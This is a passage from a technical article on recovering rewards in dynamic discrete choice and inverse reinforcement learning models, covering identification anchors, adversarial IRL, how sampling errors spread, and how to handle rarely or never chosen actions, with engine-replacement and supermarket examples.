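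Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the same problem in a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. A firm pays an entry cost when it enters, earns profits minus fixed costs while it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Analysts rarely have data on these amounts, so they commonly set one of them to zero. If they wrongly set the scrap value to zero, entering looks less attractive, and the estimated entry cost must be low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. They can then wrongly predict that a subsidy cutting entry costs by some percentage will reduce entry, because a percentage cut to a negative cost makes entering less attractive. If they instead wrongly set fixed costs to zero, they overestimate entry costs and scrap values, and exaggerate how much the subsidy increases entry and exit.

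Scott had earlier estimated a model of whether American field owners plant crops, setting some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. He and his co-authors then added resale prices of farmland, which they treated as a measure of V(s), the information that choices don't supply. With these prices included, a test rejected the assumption that those switching costs were zero. The old and new models still agreed on how much more land owners would plant if crop returns rose permanently. But they predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. The new model is also open to question, because using land prices this way requires assumptions about how the land market works.

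Assuming a formula for the rewards can determine some predictions that would otherwise be undetermined. For example, economists often ask what would happen if market conditions became more volatile, which is a change in transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions of this type are identified if the reward formulas they use are correct. They also warn that identifying the effect on behaviour isn't always enough to identify the effect on welfare.

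Another option is to replace anchors with milder restrictions, such as that entry costs are positive, and compute the whole range of predictions consistent with them. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They applied the method to a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared three ways for a government to encourage exports. The study found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, provided scrap values are the same in every state. If scrap values can differ, subsidising the cost of starting to export could give the highest net return. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, at least in other industries, because Kalouptsidi had earlier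 used prices of new and demolished ships to show that scrap values in shipping vary dramatically with market conditions.

### Observing a second environment

If the analyst can observe the same person in two different environments, she may not need an anchor. Suppose she sees the engine manager's choices both before and after the sturdier engines arrive. She fixes the reward of replacing a low-wear engine at 0 but leaves the reward of replacing a high-wear one as an unknown, u. Applying the recovery formula to the present behaviour gives a reward of 3.44 − 0.9u for keeping a low-wear engine. Applying it to the behaviour with sturdier engines, using the true frequencies before rounding, gives 3.89 − 0.45u. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two expressions must be equal, and u must be −1. The reward of keeping a low-wear engine is then 4.34, which is the correct value.

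This works because the sturdier engines change how much of the value of keeping lies in the future. Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, two environments with the same reward and the same size of shocks identify the reward up to a constant if their transitions or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "enough" means here. Identification fails if applying a different shaping term in each environment can produce the same reward. The constant remains unknown, so even with two environments the city can't predict what a 50% subsidy would do. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations may be so close to redundant that small errors in the frequencies lead to large errors in the rewards.

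*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of people who share a reward but face different transitions. It also proves that identification fails when some state variables are exogenous, meaning that nobody's actions affect them. Suppose the manager dislikes months with high fuel prices, whatever he does with the engine. His dislike lowers the value of keeping and replacing equally, so it doesn't affect his choices. Failing to recover it matters little for predicting his behaviour, as long as he can't control fuel prices, but it matters for judging how well off he is.

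A deadline can partly substitute for a second environment. Future consequences matter less as the end approaches, so changes in behaviour help to separate their influence from that of immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the analyst knows the payoff at the end, and people's actions lead to varied enough paths through the states. Magnac and Thesmar had concluded that a final date is far from enough to solve the problem. The results are compatible because Magnac and Thesmar's model lets preferences differ from period to period, so behaviour near the deadline reveals little about earlier rewards.

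### Why adversarial methods meet the same limit

In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which tries to learn the split between reward and future value instead of assuming an anchor. It trains two neural-network systems against each other. One is a learner that acts in the environment. The other is a classifier, called the discriminator, that sees a state, an action and the next state, and estimates whether they came from the person or the learner. The classifier computes a score with a built-in shaping term:

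f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + βh(s') − h(s)

The method is meant to fit g to the reward and h to the value of the states. The classifier estimates the probability that the person produced the step as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's choice probability. Training rewards the learner for steps that look like the person's.

Ideally, the learner behaves exactly like the person, and the classifier can do no better than 50%. Its formula then implies exp(f) = π(a|s), so f = ln π(a|s). Kang points out that these are the same log probabilities an economist would get by counting choices. AIRL still has to divide them between g and h. If g can depend on the action, then for any h in the engine problem there is a g that makes the sum equal ln π(a|s), and the classifier performs equally well with every such pair. One pair gives rewards of 3.44 and 1.65 for keeping the engine, another gives 4.34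 and 1.55, and h = 0 gives ln π.

Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g is correct up to a constant under stricter conditions. The reward must depend only on the state, each action in a given state must always lead to the same next state, the possible transitions must connect the states closely enough, and training must reach the ideal outcome. When transitions are random, the score depends on which state comes next but ln π does not, so the two may never match exactly.

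A reward that depends only on the state is reasonable for some robot tasks. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. The reward from AIRL let it develop a new crawling gait, while an earlier adversarial method, whose learned reward was tied to the original transitions, failed completely. But a state-only reward rarely suits economic decisions, where actions have costs, and it can't fit the data in the engine problem. Keeping and replacing lead to the same next states at any wear, so if their immediate rewards were also equal, the manager would replace low-wear and high-wear engines equally often.

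To use AIRL where actions have costs, researchers have started using anchors again. Rawat and Rust report on a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues applied it to people who read fiction in instalments and pay to continue. Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero and leads to a final state with no further value, which fixes both h and g. They used the recovered rewards to evaluate pricing policies, such as making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones. The rewards are wrong if stopping feels worse at a cliffhanger than after a dull chapter, and the readers' choices in that one environment couldn't reveal the error.

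## How far do small estimation errors spread?

Analysts estimate choice probabilities from frequencies in a finite sample, so the estimates are always slightly wrong. The inversion turns an error in a frequency into an error in a value difference, and calculating rewards then spreads that error to other situations. The final error may be negligible or larger than the reward itself, depending mainly on how rare the action is and where the anchor action leads.

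### Errors within one situation

With two actions, the value difference is the log-odds ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. The slope of this function is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.01. Overestimating p by a tenth of a percentage point therefore changes the value difference by 0.004 at p = 0.5 and by about 0.1 at p = 0.01.

Frequencies of rare actions do vary less from sample to sample. With n independent observations, the standard error of a frequency is √(p(1−p)/n). But as p falls, the slope rises faster than this standard error shrinks, and multiplying the two gives the approximate standard error of the value difference:

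1/√(np(1−p))

The standard error of an action's estimated value, measured in log-odds, is about 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of observations and p is the probability of choosing the action. With 1,000 observations, it is 0.06 at p = 0.5, 0.32 at p = 0.01 and 1.0 at p = 0.001. For a rare action, np(1−p) is close to the expected number of times it is chosen, so precision depends almost entirely on that count. Ten rare choices give a standard error of about 0.32 whether they come from 1,000 records or 100,000. Estimating the value of a 1% action as precisely as that of a 50% action in 1,000 records takes about 25,000 records.

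With more than two actions, the standard error of the estimated gap in value between a and a' is √(1/(nπ(a)) + 1/(nπ(a'))). For the commuter who drives on 60% of mornings, takes the bus on 30% and cycles on 10%, observing a thousand mornings gives a standard error of 0.07 for the gap between driving and the bus, and 0.12 for the gap between the bus and cycling.

The curve also creates a bias. Suppose people take an action 1% of the time, so an analyst with 1,000 observations expects to see it ten times. If she sees it five times, her estimate of the log-odds is 0.70 too low, but if she sees it fifteen times, it is only 0.41 too high. Errors that average out in the frequency therefore don't average out in the log-odds, and the rare action looks worse than it is. The bias is approximately (2p − 1)/(2np(1−p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and −0.05 in this example.

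A bias of 0.05 hardly matters next to a standard error of 0.32, but it matters more when the analyst combines many situations to estimate a few reward parameters. Averaging over 90 situations like this one reduces the standard error to about 0.03 but leaves the bias at 0.05.

### From one situation to another

In the engine problem, the manager replaces 10% of low-wear engines and 40% of high-wear ones, and the reward of keeping a high-wear engine comes out at 1.65. Suppose the analyst estimates 5% instead of 10% for low-wear engines and gets everything else right. The reward of keeping a high-wear engine is now

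ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.28

Her data on high-wear engines are perfect, but this reward is too high by 0.62 because the estimated advantage of having a low-wear engine next month has risen from ln 4 to ln 8. The reward of keeping a low-wear engine rises from 3.44 to 4.82 because the estimation error affects it twice, through its own log-odds and through the estimated future value.

The state values change far more than the rewards. V(low) rises from 23.0 to 30.0 because the analyst's equation, V(low) = −ln π + 0.9 V(low), includes the same error of 0.69 in every future month. If the log-probability of the anchor action is off by at most δ in every state, the state values can be off by as much as δ + βδ + β²δ + … = δ/(1−β). Rawat and Rust give a bound with the same factor for approximate solutions to planning problems. The factor is 10 at β = 0.9 and 10,000 at Rust's 0.9999.

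Rewards are much less affected because they depend on differences between state values. In the example, V(high) rises by 6.2, nearly as much as V(low), so the gap between them grows by only 0.69. If the log-probability of the anchor is off by the same δ in every state, all state values shift by δ/(1−β), and the shift cancels when the analyst subtracts the expected future value of one action from that of another. The error then enters each reward only once, through the log-odds in its own state. Kang gives a similar example, in which the analyst wrongly assumes that the shocks average zero. If they average 0.577, every Q is off by the same amount, 5.2 units at β = 0.9, and the choice probabilities don't change.

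Errors that differ between states can be much more harmful. Imagine a worker who lives in one of two towns, A and B, and decides every year whether to stay or move to the other. The analyst uses staying as the anchor, with a reward of 0 in both towns. Since staying leads back to the same town, V(A) = −ln π(stay|A)/(1−β), and likewise for B. The reward of moving from A to B is then

ln[π(move|A)/π(stay|A)] + β/(1−β) · [ln π(stay|B) − ln π(stay|A)]

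With β = 0.95, the multiplier β/(1−β) is 19. If the worker stays half the time in both towns, the true reward of moving is zero. But an analyst who estimates the probability of staying in town B as 0.525 instead of 0.50 gets a reward of 19 × ln(0.525/0.50) ≈ 0.93. With 400 observations of the worker's choices in town B, that 0.025 error in the probability is only one standard error.

When both frequencies come from samples, the standard error of this reward is about 28/√n, with n observations in each town. Reducing it to 0.1 requires about 80,000 observations per town, compared with 400 for the log-odds alone.

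### Why renewal limits the spread

The engine problem avoids the large multiplier because replacing an engine is a renewal action, which leads to the same state regardless of what came before. Keeping the engine now and replacing it next month leaves the manager with the same low-wear engine as replacing it in both months. The analyst therefore needs only next month's replacement probabilities, and errors in those probabilities are weighted by β. A terminal action, such as sterilisation in Hotz and Miller's study, limits the spread of errors in a similar way.

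Finite dependence is the general version of this idea. V equals Q plus a correction for every action, so it also equals any weighted average of these sums whose weights add up to one. Hao and Kasahara look for weights that make the distribution of later states the same whichever action the person takes now. If such weights exist, the distant future drops out of the comparison, and so do errors in estimating it. The weights can be negative, and large weights of either sign would magnify the errors that remain.

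The two towns satisfy this condition as well. Staying in A this year and moving next year leads to B, and so does moving this year and then staying. The multiplier remains, though, because both paths contain one move, and delaying it by a year changes the discounted total by only (1−β) times its reward, or one twentieth. The worker's choices reveal only this twentieth, so the analyst has to multiply by 20 to recover the whole reward. Finite dependence therefore prevents this multiplication only if the two paths differ enough in the rewards the analyst wants to learn. In the engine problem they do, because one path includes keeping the engine and the other doesn't.

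### Errors in the transitions

The analyst also has to estimate how likely each state is to follow each action. In the engine problem, a kept low-wear engine always has high wear the next month. If she wrongly estimates this probability as 90%, her estimate of the reward for keeping a low-wear engine falls by 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.12, where 0.9 is the discount factor, 0.1 is the error in the probability, and 1.39 is the advantage of low wear over high wear. Errors in these probabilities matter little when the possible next states have similar values.

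Small estimation errors matter more when they concern the anchor, because the analyst applies the anchor's transitions repeatedly to compute the state values. Suppose the worker chooses to stay 50% of the time in A and 60% in B, but her employer transfers her to the other town in 1% of the cases where she chooses to stay. The true reward of moving from A to B is 2.49. An analyst who overlooks the transfers gets 3.46, because she assumes that a worker who always chose to stay would remain in the same town forever. The mistake is easy to make, since there is a 13% chance of seeing no transfers in 200 observed decisions to stay.

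### Bias in simulated bus data

Formulas with few parameters reduce random error because each parameter draws on many states. This averaging doesn't remove bias, as simulations by Hotz and colleagues show. They generated 100 samples for each design from a bus model with 90 mileage categories and a discount factor of 0.9. Using raw frequencies from samples of 10,000 bus-months, they obtained the average replacement cost estimate of 6.51 mentioned earlier, compared with a true value of 8.0.

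These estimates varied less than those from maximum likelihood, with a standard deviation across samples of 0.27 compared with 0.43. But the true cost was more than five standard deviations above their average, so a researcher who repeated the study on new samples would have got similar estimates that were too low.

Hotz and colleagues suspected that this bias came from having to leave out categories that contained no replacements. The remaining categories tended to be those where replacements were unusually frequent by chance, which makes replacement look cheap. Curvature would cause the opposite bias, making replacement look rarer and more expensive.

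A standard correction, which adds a small term to the numerator and denominator of the odds, made the bias slightly worse. Kernel smoothing, which replaces each frequency with a weighted average of those at nearby mileages, worked better and raised the average estimate to 7.50. The average estimate reached 7.88 with 50,000 bus-months.

Smoothing had the opposite effect in a second design, where the replacement cost was only 2.0. Managers then replaced engines so often that few buses got past the twentieth mileage category. The raw frequencies gave a replacement cost of 1.99 but underestimated the running cost at 0.071 instead of 0.090. The degree of smoothing that had worked best before lowered the running cost estimate to 0.046, because it filled nearly empty categories with guesses based on other categories. Dropping those categories gave estimates of 2.00 and 0.080. The best remedy thus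 depends on whether the action or the state is rare, and Hotz and colleagues call their advice tentative because they tested it on only one simple model.

### Iterating the estimate

In nested pseudo-likelihood, the analyst fits the rewards, uses them to predict new choice probabilities, and fits again. The procedure relies on the fact that a person who already behaves optimally can gain nothing from a small change in her choice probabilities. If the rewards are right, a small error in those probabilities therefore has almost no effect on the computed value of her future.

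The engine problem shows how strong this effect is. If the analyst knows the true rewards but computes the state values as if the manager replaced 5% of low-wear engines instead of 10%, she gets 1.37 for the advantage of low wear over high wear. The correct value is 1.39. When she inverted the same wrong frequency without knowing the rewards, she got 2.08. From 1.37, she predicts that the manager replaces 9.9% of low-wear engines, so one update removes nearly all of the original error.

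Rare actions also distort this calculation less. The average shock on a chosen action, −ln π, grows without limit as π falls toward zero, but the analyst multiplies it by π, the probability that the person takes the action. For an action with a probability of 0.001, the product is about 0.007.

*Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002) shows that, in very large samples, the estimates after one or more rounds have the same distribution as maximum likelihood estimates. One round gives a version of Hotz and Miller's estimator. For this version, noisy frequencies reduce precision in samples of ordinary size, but this loss disappears in the limit as the sample grows.

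In a 1999 working paper, Aguirregabiria and Mira tested how much the extra rounds help in samples of realistic size. They simulated Rust's bus model with 200 mileage categories, using his data to set the costs, and drew 500 samples at each of three sizes (2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 observations). One round performed poorly even in the larger samples. Two rounds came very close to maximum likelihood at every sample size, and further rounds added little.

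This comparison may overstate how well the second round performs. In a model with two actions and one state variable, the starting frequencies are very imprecise only in samples so small that maximum likelihood is imprecise too. Aguirregabiria and Mira therefore ran a harsher test, starting from random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of frequencies from the data. The first-round estimates were much worse, but the second-round estimates were still close to maximum likelihood. In a separate comparison on Rust's data, with 500 mileage categories, running the procedure to the end from smoothed frequencies took between a ninth and a nineteenth of the time Rust's method took.

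The second round can improve on the first only because the reward formula has few parameters. The formula links the states, so data from well-observed mileages help correct the probabilities at the others. If every state has its own free reward, the first round's predicted probabilities equal the frequencies, and further rounds change nothing.

### Correcting for errors in the first stage

When there are many state variables, analysts increasingly use machine learning to estimate the choice probabilities. These methods simplify, for example by smoothing over similar states or ignoring weak predictors. This reduces noise but biases the estimated probabilities, and the bias carries over into the estimated rewards.

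*Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues, 2016) gives a general way to limit the effect of first-stage errors. A typical two-step estimator picks the reward parameters that make the weighted differences between actual choices and predicted probabilities average to zero. First-stage errors shift this average roughly in proportion to their size. The paper adds a second term, built from the first stage's prediction errors. When the first-stage estimates are correct, this term averages zero and doesn't change the answer. When they are slightly wrong, it shifts by the same amount as the original average but in the opposite direction.

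The remaining error in the final estimate is proportional to the square of the first-stage error. This helps a lot when the first stage uses machine learning, whose errors often shrink more slowly with sample size than ordinary sampling error does. With 10,000 observations, ordinary sampling error is on the order of 0.01. A first-stage error of 0.1 is about ten times as large, but its square is also 0.01. The analyst also splits the sample so that she never evaluates a choice with probabilities estimated from that same choice.

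To test the correction, Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a manager loosely based on Zurcher who replaces about one engine in eight. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations each and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true parameter. With an accurate method, 95% of the intervals should contain it.

| First-stage method | Running cost: plain | Running cost: corrected | Replacement cost: plain | Replacement cost: corrected |
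|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | 1% | 95% | 86% | 92% |
| Quadratic regression | 91% | 95% | 89% | 92% |
| Lasso (drops weak predictors) | 74% | 93% | 84% | 95% |
| Random forest | 91% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Boosted trees | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

With kernel smoothing and no correction, the interval for the running cost missed the true value in 99% of samples. The correction fixed this and slightly reduced the spread of the estimates. With the lasso, the correction increased the spread, from 0.28 to 0.36 for the replacement cost. The two methods based on decision trees gave noisier estimates, and their intervals were wider than necessary, so they contained the true value too often.

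Some parts of the correction divide by choice probabilities, which is dangerous when an estimated probability is close to zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest using the probabilities implied by the reward model there instead of the machine-learning estimates. Their formula also relies on a renewal action, but *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice* (2018) derives a similar correction for models without one.

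### Newer estimators

Until recently, corrections of this kind required the analyst to write down a formula for the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* removes this requirement by using flexible estimates of both the choice probabilities and the transitions. Its estimators are efficient, meaning that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator based on the same assumptions has a smaller standard error. Some of the quantities they estimate don't require an anchor. For example, to compare how well two decision rules would serve the person in her present environment, the analyst can use ln π(a|s) as the reward. It differs from the true reward by a shaping term, which adds the same amount to the total value of both rules and so cancels when they are compared.

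The guarantees require every action to have a probability above some fixed minimum in every state. They also assume that the logit model and the discount factor are correct. If either is wrong, the confidence interval will be centred on the wrong number but look just as precise.

Another approach avoids estimating the transitions separately. The CCP estimator needs long-run sums of rewards and shocks, and Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) compute them by temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning. The analyst starts with a guess for the long-run sum that follows each state and action. For each recorded step, she compares the guess with the immediate amount plus β times the guess for the next recorded state and action, then adjusts the first guess to reduce the gap. Because she uses the recorded next state, she doesn't need a model of the transitions. According to *Efficient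 Inference*, Adusumilli and Eckardt also derive a correction that makes the estimated reward parameters insensitive to small errors in these sums.

Temporal-difference learning removes errors caused by a badly specified transition model, but it can't supply transitions that never occurred in the sample. If the worker's records contain no transfers, it also treats staying as permanent. Kang points out a further limit of the simplest version, which represents the long-run sums as weighted combinations of chosen features of the state. If no such combination matches the true sums, the method can only approximate them, even with more data.

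Versions that train neural networks have another problem. They can be trained to minimise the squared gap between Q and the estimate of Q from one recorded step, but part of this gap is due to chance, because the step could have led to a different state. Rawat and Rust show that the expected squared gap equals the error the analyst wants to minimise plus β² times the variance of the next state's value. Training can therefore reduce the total by making the values of the possible next states more similar than they should be. One solution is to estimate the average value of the next state with a second network and subtract the variance, but this makes the optimisation problem harder.

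V can also be far from its true value even when it nearly satisfies the planning equation. Adding a constant C to the true V violates the equation by only (1−β)C, which is 1 when C is 20 and β is 0.95. This error is harmless for choices and rewards because the constant cancels. Rawat and Rust report that Nguyen (2025) gets more accurate decision rules by subtracting the error at a reference state from the errors at all other states, so that training focuses on the differences between states.

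### Errors that better methods leave behind

None of these methods would help in the two-town problem. It has one free reward for each frequency, so iterating returns the first answer. The simple calculation is already efficient, yet its standard error is 28/√n, or 1.4 shock units with 400 observations per town. The error is this large because the worker's choices contain little information about the reward of moving.

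The analyst can reduce the standard error by assuming that moving from A to B has the same reward as moving from B to A. The terms with the multiplier of 19 have opposite signs in the two directions, so they cancel when she averages the two equations. The reward of moving is then the average of the two log-odds. With estimated staying probabilities of 0.50 and 0.525, she gets −0.05 instead of 0.93, and the standard error falls from 1.4 to 0.07. If the assumption is false, the estimate will be wrong however many observations she collects, and the standard error will not include that error.

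## What can be learned about actions that are rarely or never chosen?

If an action never appears in the records, its observed frequency is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the inversion gives the action an infinitely low value. This is usually wrong, because small samples often miss actions that people sometimes take. An action with a true probability of 0.01 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% chance of not appearing in 100 observations. In a choice between two actions, its true value is 4.6 shock units below the alternative's, a large but finite gap.

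### What a zero count rules out

An action's absence from 300 trials still limits how good it can be. If its probability is p, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 0.01. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 1%. In a binary choice, the action's value is then at least ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 below the alternative's. The gap has no upper limit, because the data are consistent with any smaller probability.

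More data raise this lower bound slowly. If the action never occurs in n trials, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, so ten times as many trials add only 2.3 to the lower bound on the gap. To show that a gap is at least 10, the analyst needs about 66,000 trials in which nobody takes the action.

A bad action and a catastrophic one therefore look alike in the records. In Harold Zurcher's bus company, one shock unit was worth about $750. An action that cost him $6,000 more than the alternative would have a gap of 8 units, and would be absent from a sample of 300 records 90% of the time. An action that cost him $6 million more would be absent every time. If an action never appears in the sample, the odds that it cost $6 million more rather than $6,000 more therefore rise by a factor of only 1.1.

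People also avoid whole situations, which leaves no choice frequencies from which to recover values. A careful driver's records, for example, contain no choices made at the edge of a cliff. Rawat and Rust report that some methods for imitating experts check the planning equation only for states and actions in the expert's records, which leaves Q undetermined everywhere else.

### Replacing the zero with a number

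The simplest fix is to add a small constant c to the count of each action before taking logarithms. If a person took one action 300 times and a second action never, the gap becomes ln((300 + c)/c). The table compares this gap with the gap for a person who took the second action once.

| Constant added | Gap if taken 0 times in 300 | Gap if taken once in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
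| 0.1 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.00001 | 17.2 | 5.7 |

Every number in the middle column is above 4.6, so the data give no strong reason to reject any of them. A single occurrence makes the constant fairly unimportant.

Researchers use constants from both ends of this table. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan (2022), in *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling*, note that 1 is typical in language processing, but use 0.00001 in their simulations of bus engines. They needed a constant because they estimate probabilities from one part of the data and test them on another, where a single choice with an estimated probability of zero would give the whole model a score of minus infinity.

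Adding the right constant to an action's count makes the logarithm correct on average, but that constant depends on the expected count, which is what the analyst is trying to learn. Gandhi, Lu and Shi (2023), in *Estimating demand for differentiated products with zeroes in market share data*, calculated the constant for a wide range of cases and found that it is never more than about 0.5. It is 0.08 when the expected count is 0.1, and just under 0.01 when the expected count is 0.01. For very rare actions, then, the right constant is almost the same as the expected count.

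Adding a constant is also a way of using a prior, a distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the probability before she sees the data. Adding 1 to both counts gives her average estimate if she starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely. After no occurrences in 300 trials, this prior gives a 95% range of 4.4 to 9.4 for the gap. Adding 0.5 corresponds to a prior that favours probabilities near 0 and 1, which gives a range of 4.8 to 13.3. The lower end hardly changes because it comes mostly from the data, but the upper end comes from the prior, so she should be able to defend that prior on other grounds.

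### Borrowing from other situations

Smoothing estimates the probability of a rarely or never chosen action using choices from similar states. If Zurcher replaced none of 300 engines at one mileage and three of 300 at the next, pooling them gives a replacement probability of 0.5% and a value gap of 5.3. This assumes he treats the two mileages alike. If he replaces engines more often as they wear, pooling makes replacement look too attractive at the lower mileage.

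Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan used an algorithm to choose which buses to pool. In one set of simulations, each bus was described by ten extra variables, but only two mattered, and they divided the buses into four groups. The true running cost was 0.2 per unit of mileage. When the algorithm could form four groups, its average estimates ranged from 0.194 to 0.201 across twelve designs. Pooling all the buses gave an estimate as low as 0.123. Allowing two groups was usually more accurate than pooling all the buses, but it was less accurate in two designs, and in one of these the estimate fell from 0.170 to 0.096.

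Trimming drops the situations in which an action is too rare. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) keeps only markets whose choice probabilities lie between two fixed cut-offs, which excludes any market where everybody or nobody takes the option. With enough choices per market, sampling noise almost never affects which markets remain, but the estimate describes only those markets. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) likewise notes that trimming in studies of treatment effects generally changes the quantity being estimated, unless something such as a constant effect links the people who remain to those who were dropped.

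Another option is to assume a formula for the rewards and fit it by maximum likelihood. This avoids taking the logarithm of a zero frequency, because the likelihood uses the probability of seeing no replacements in 300 records, (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the probability of replacement in each record. The formula must then hold even where nobody takes the action. Suppose keeping an engine is worth 3, 4 and 5 units more than replacing it at 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 miles. A straight line through these points predicts a gap of 6 for a new engine, which gives a 48% chance of no replacements in 300 records. If the true gap were 60, there would almost certainly be none. The records are consistent with both gaps, so the estimate of 6 depends on the assumption of a straight line.

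A formula doesn't help if it gives the missing action its own parameter, because the likelihood keeps rising as that parameter falls, and the estimate again goes to minus infinity.

### Products that nobody bought

Economists who study demand face this problem on a large scale. They treat a product's market share as a choice probability and invert it to get the product's average value relative to buying nothing in the category. They then use a regression to estimate how this value depends on price.

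Gandhi and colleagues examined records from 93 Dominick's Finer Foods supermarkets around Chicago, covering 1989 to 1997. In an average week, 24% of a store's frozen juices and 59% of its toothbrushes had zero sales. More customers would not necessarily remove these zeros. If firms keep adding products until the least popular ones barely cover their fixed costs, those products will always have low expected sales. A product that sells one unit a week on average sells none in 37% of weeks, however many people visit the shop.

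Many analysts drop products with zero sales from the data, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. An expensive can of tuna may sell because the shop displayed it prominently, while an equally expensive can without a display sells nothing and is dropped. The expensive products that remain are unusually appealing for reasons the analyst can't see, so high prices seem to reduce sales less than they really do.

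For canned tuna, Gandhi and colleagues estimated a price coefficient of −0.39 when they dropped observations with zero sales and −1.03 with a method that accounts for them. Under the first estimate, a 1% price rise reduces a product's sales by 0.57% on average, compared with 1.51% under the second. The share of products whose sales would fall by less than 1% after such a rise drops from 90% to 28%. The first estimate also looks much more precise than it should, with a standard error of 0.005. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.319, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.66 to −0.40. The true correction could therefore be much smaller than the difference between the two estimates.

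Simulations give a clearer measure of the bias because the true answer is known. Gandhi and colleagues simulated markets with 50 products and 10,000 consumers, in which the average effect of a product characteristic on value was 1. The table gives the average estimates from 1,000 data sets of 100 markets each.

| Share of zeros | Zeros dropped | One added to each count | Gandhi and colleagues' method |
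|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 18.5% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.01 |
| 41.1% | −0.29 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 52.4% | −0.09 | −0.13 | 1.02 |

With 41% zeros, dropping them gives the effect the wrong sign. The biases were about the same with 25 markets as with 100.

Gandhi and colleagues compute two logarithms for each product's sales count instead of choosing a single value for a zero. They add 2 to the count for the first, which is too high on average, and an extremely small number for the second, which is too low on average. They then look for coefficients consistent with both. Popular products determine the price effect because their two logarithms are almost equal, while products that rarely sell rule out very little because theirs are far apart.

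This works if price affects popular and unpopular products in the same way, and if every product's expected sales are above some minimum. The second assumption is often reasonable, since a supermarket probably won't stock a yogurt it expects to sell less than once in 100 weeks. But the method can't recover the separate value of a product that hardly ever sells, because the data contain too little information about it.

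Replacing zeros with tiny numbers also makes the usual standard errors unreliable. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) examined tuna data from the same supermarkets, with zeros in about 44% of the observations, and tried replacements from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻²⁰, whose logarithms range from −11.5 to −46. Standard confidence intervals require the variation in the data to be finite, and the tests rejected this condition.

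### Refused, unavailable or unnoticed

The inversion assumes that the person could have taken the action and knew about it. Suppose a commuter uses a bike-share scheme on 10% of the mornings when a bike is available, but the station is empty nine mornings out of ten, so she cycles on 1% of all mornings. An analyst who doesn't know about the empty station calculates a gap of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 between cycling and her usual bus. The true gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If the city kept the station full, she would cycle ten times as often, but the analyst would predict no change. If the station were always empty, an analyst could learn nothing from her choices about how much she likes cycling.

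Rawat and Rust avoid part of this problem by giving each state its own set of feasible actions. Every feasible action has a positive probability, and infeasible actions have no value to estimate. The analyst must therefore know which actions were feasible. An analyst can use a shop's stock records to check whether a product was on the shelf, but not whether customers noticed it.

Gandhi and colleagues compare three explanations for zero sales. In their model, customers considered the product and would occasionally buy it, but by chance nobody did that week. Dubé, Hortaçsu and Joo instead assume that no customer considered it, in which case its value could be high. Lima limits the size of the shocks, so a sufficiently unattractive product never sells. The right method depends on the cause, and Gandhi and colleagues recommend trying several when the cause is unclear.

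*Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System* (2015) finds strong evidence that shoppers consider only some of the products on sale. Ignoring this biased the estimates so much that demand could appear to rise with price. Replacing zero sales with small numbers also biased the estimates, in an unpredictable direction. Experiments that vary the available options can help show whether shoppers rejected a product or never considered it, but ordinary sales records often can't.

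### When the rare action is the anchor

A zero count for an action other than the anchor a0 mainly affects the estimate for that action. If Zurcher could also have sold his buses but never did, the reward of selling would be unknown, but the estimated rewards of keeping and replacing engines would be unaffected. A zero count for a0 is much worse, because the analyst calculates every state value from −ln π(a0|s).

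The engine manager in the earlier example replaces 40% of high-wear engines, with replacing as the anchor and β = 0.9. If he replaced no low-wear engines in 300 records, then without correcting the zero count, the estimate of V(low) is infinite. The estimated reward of keeping a high-wear engine is then infinite too, even if the data on high-wear engines are perfect. Adding 0.5 to the counts for low-wear engines makes this reward 5.3, adding 0.1 makes it 6.8, and adding 0.01 makes it 8.9.

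Replacing an engine is a renewal action, which limits the error. The two-town problem instead used staying as the anchor, which multiplied errors in the log-probability of staying by 19. If the worker never stayed in town B in 300 records, changing the constant added to the counts from 0.5 to 0.1 would change the estimated reward of moving there from A by about 30 units.

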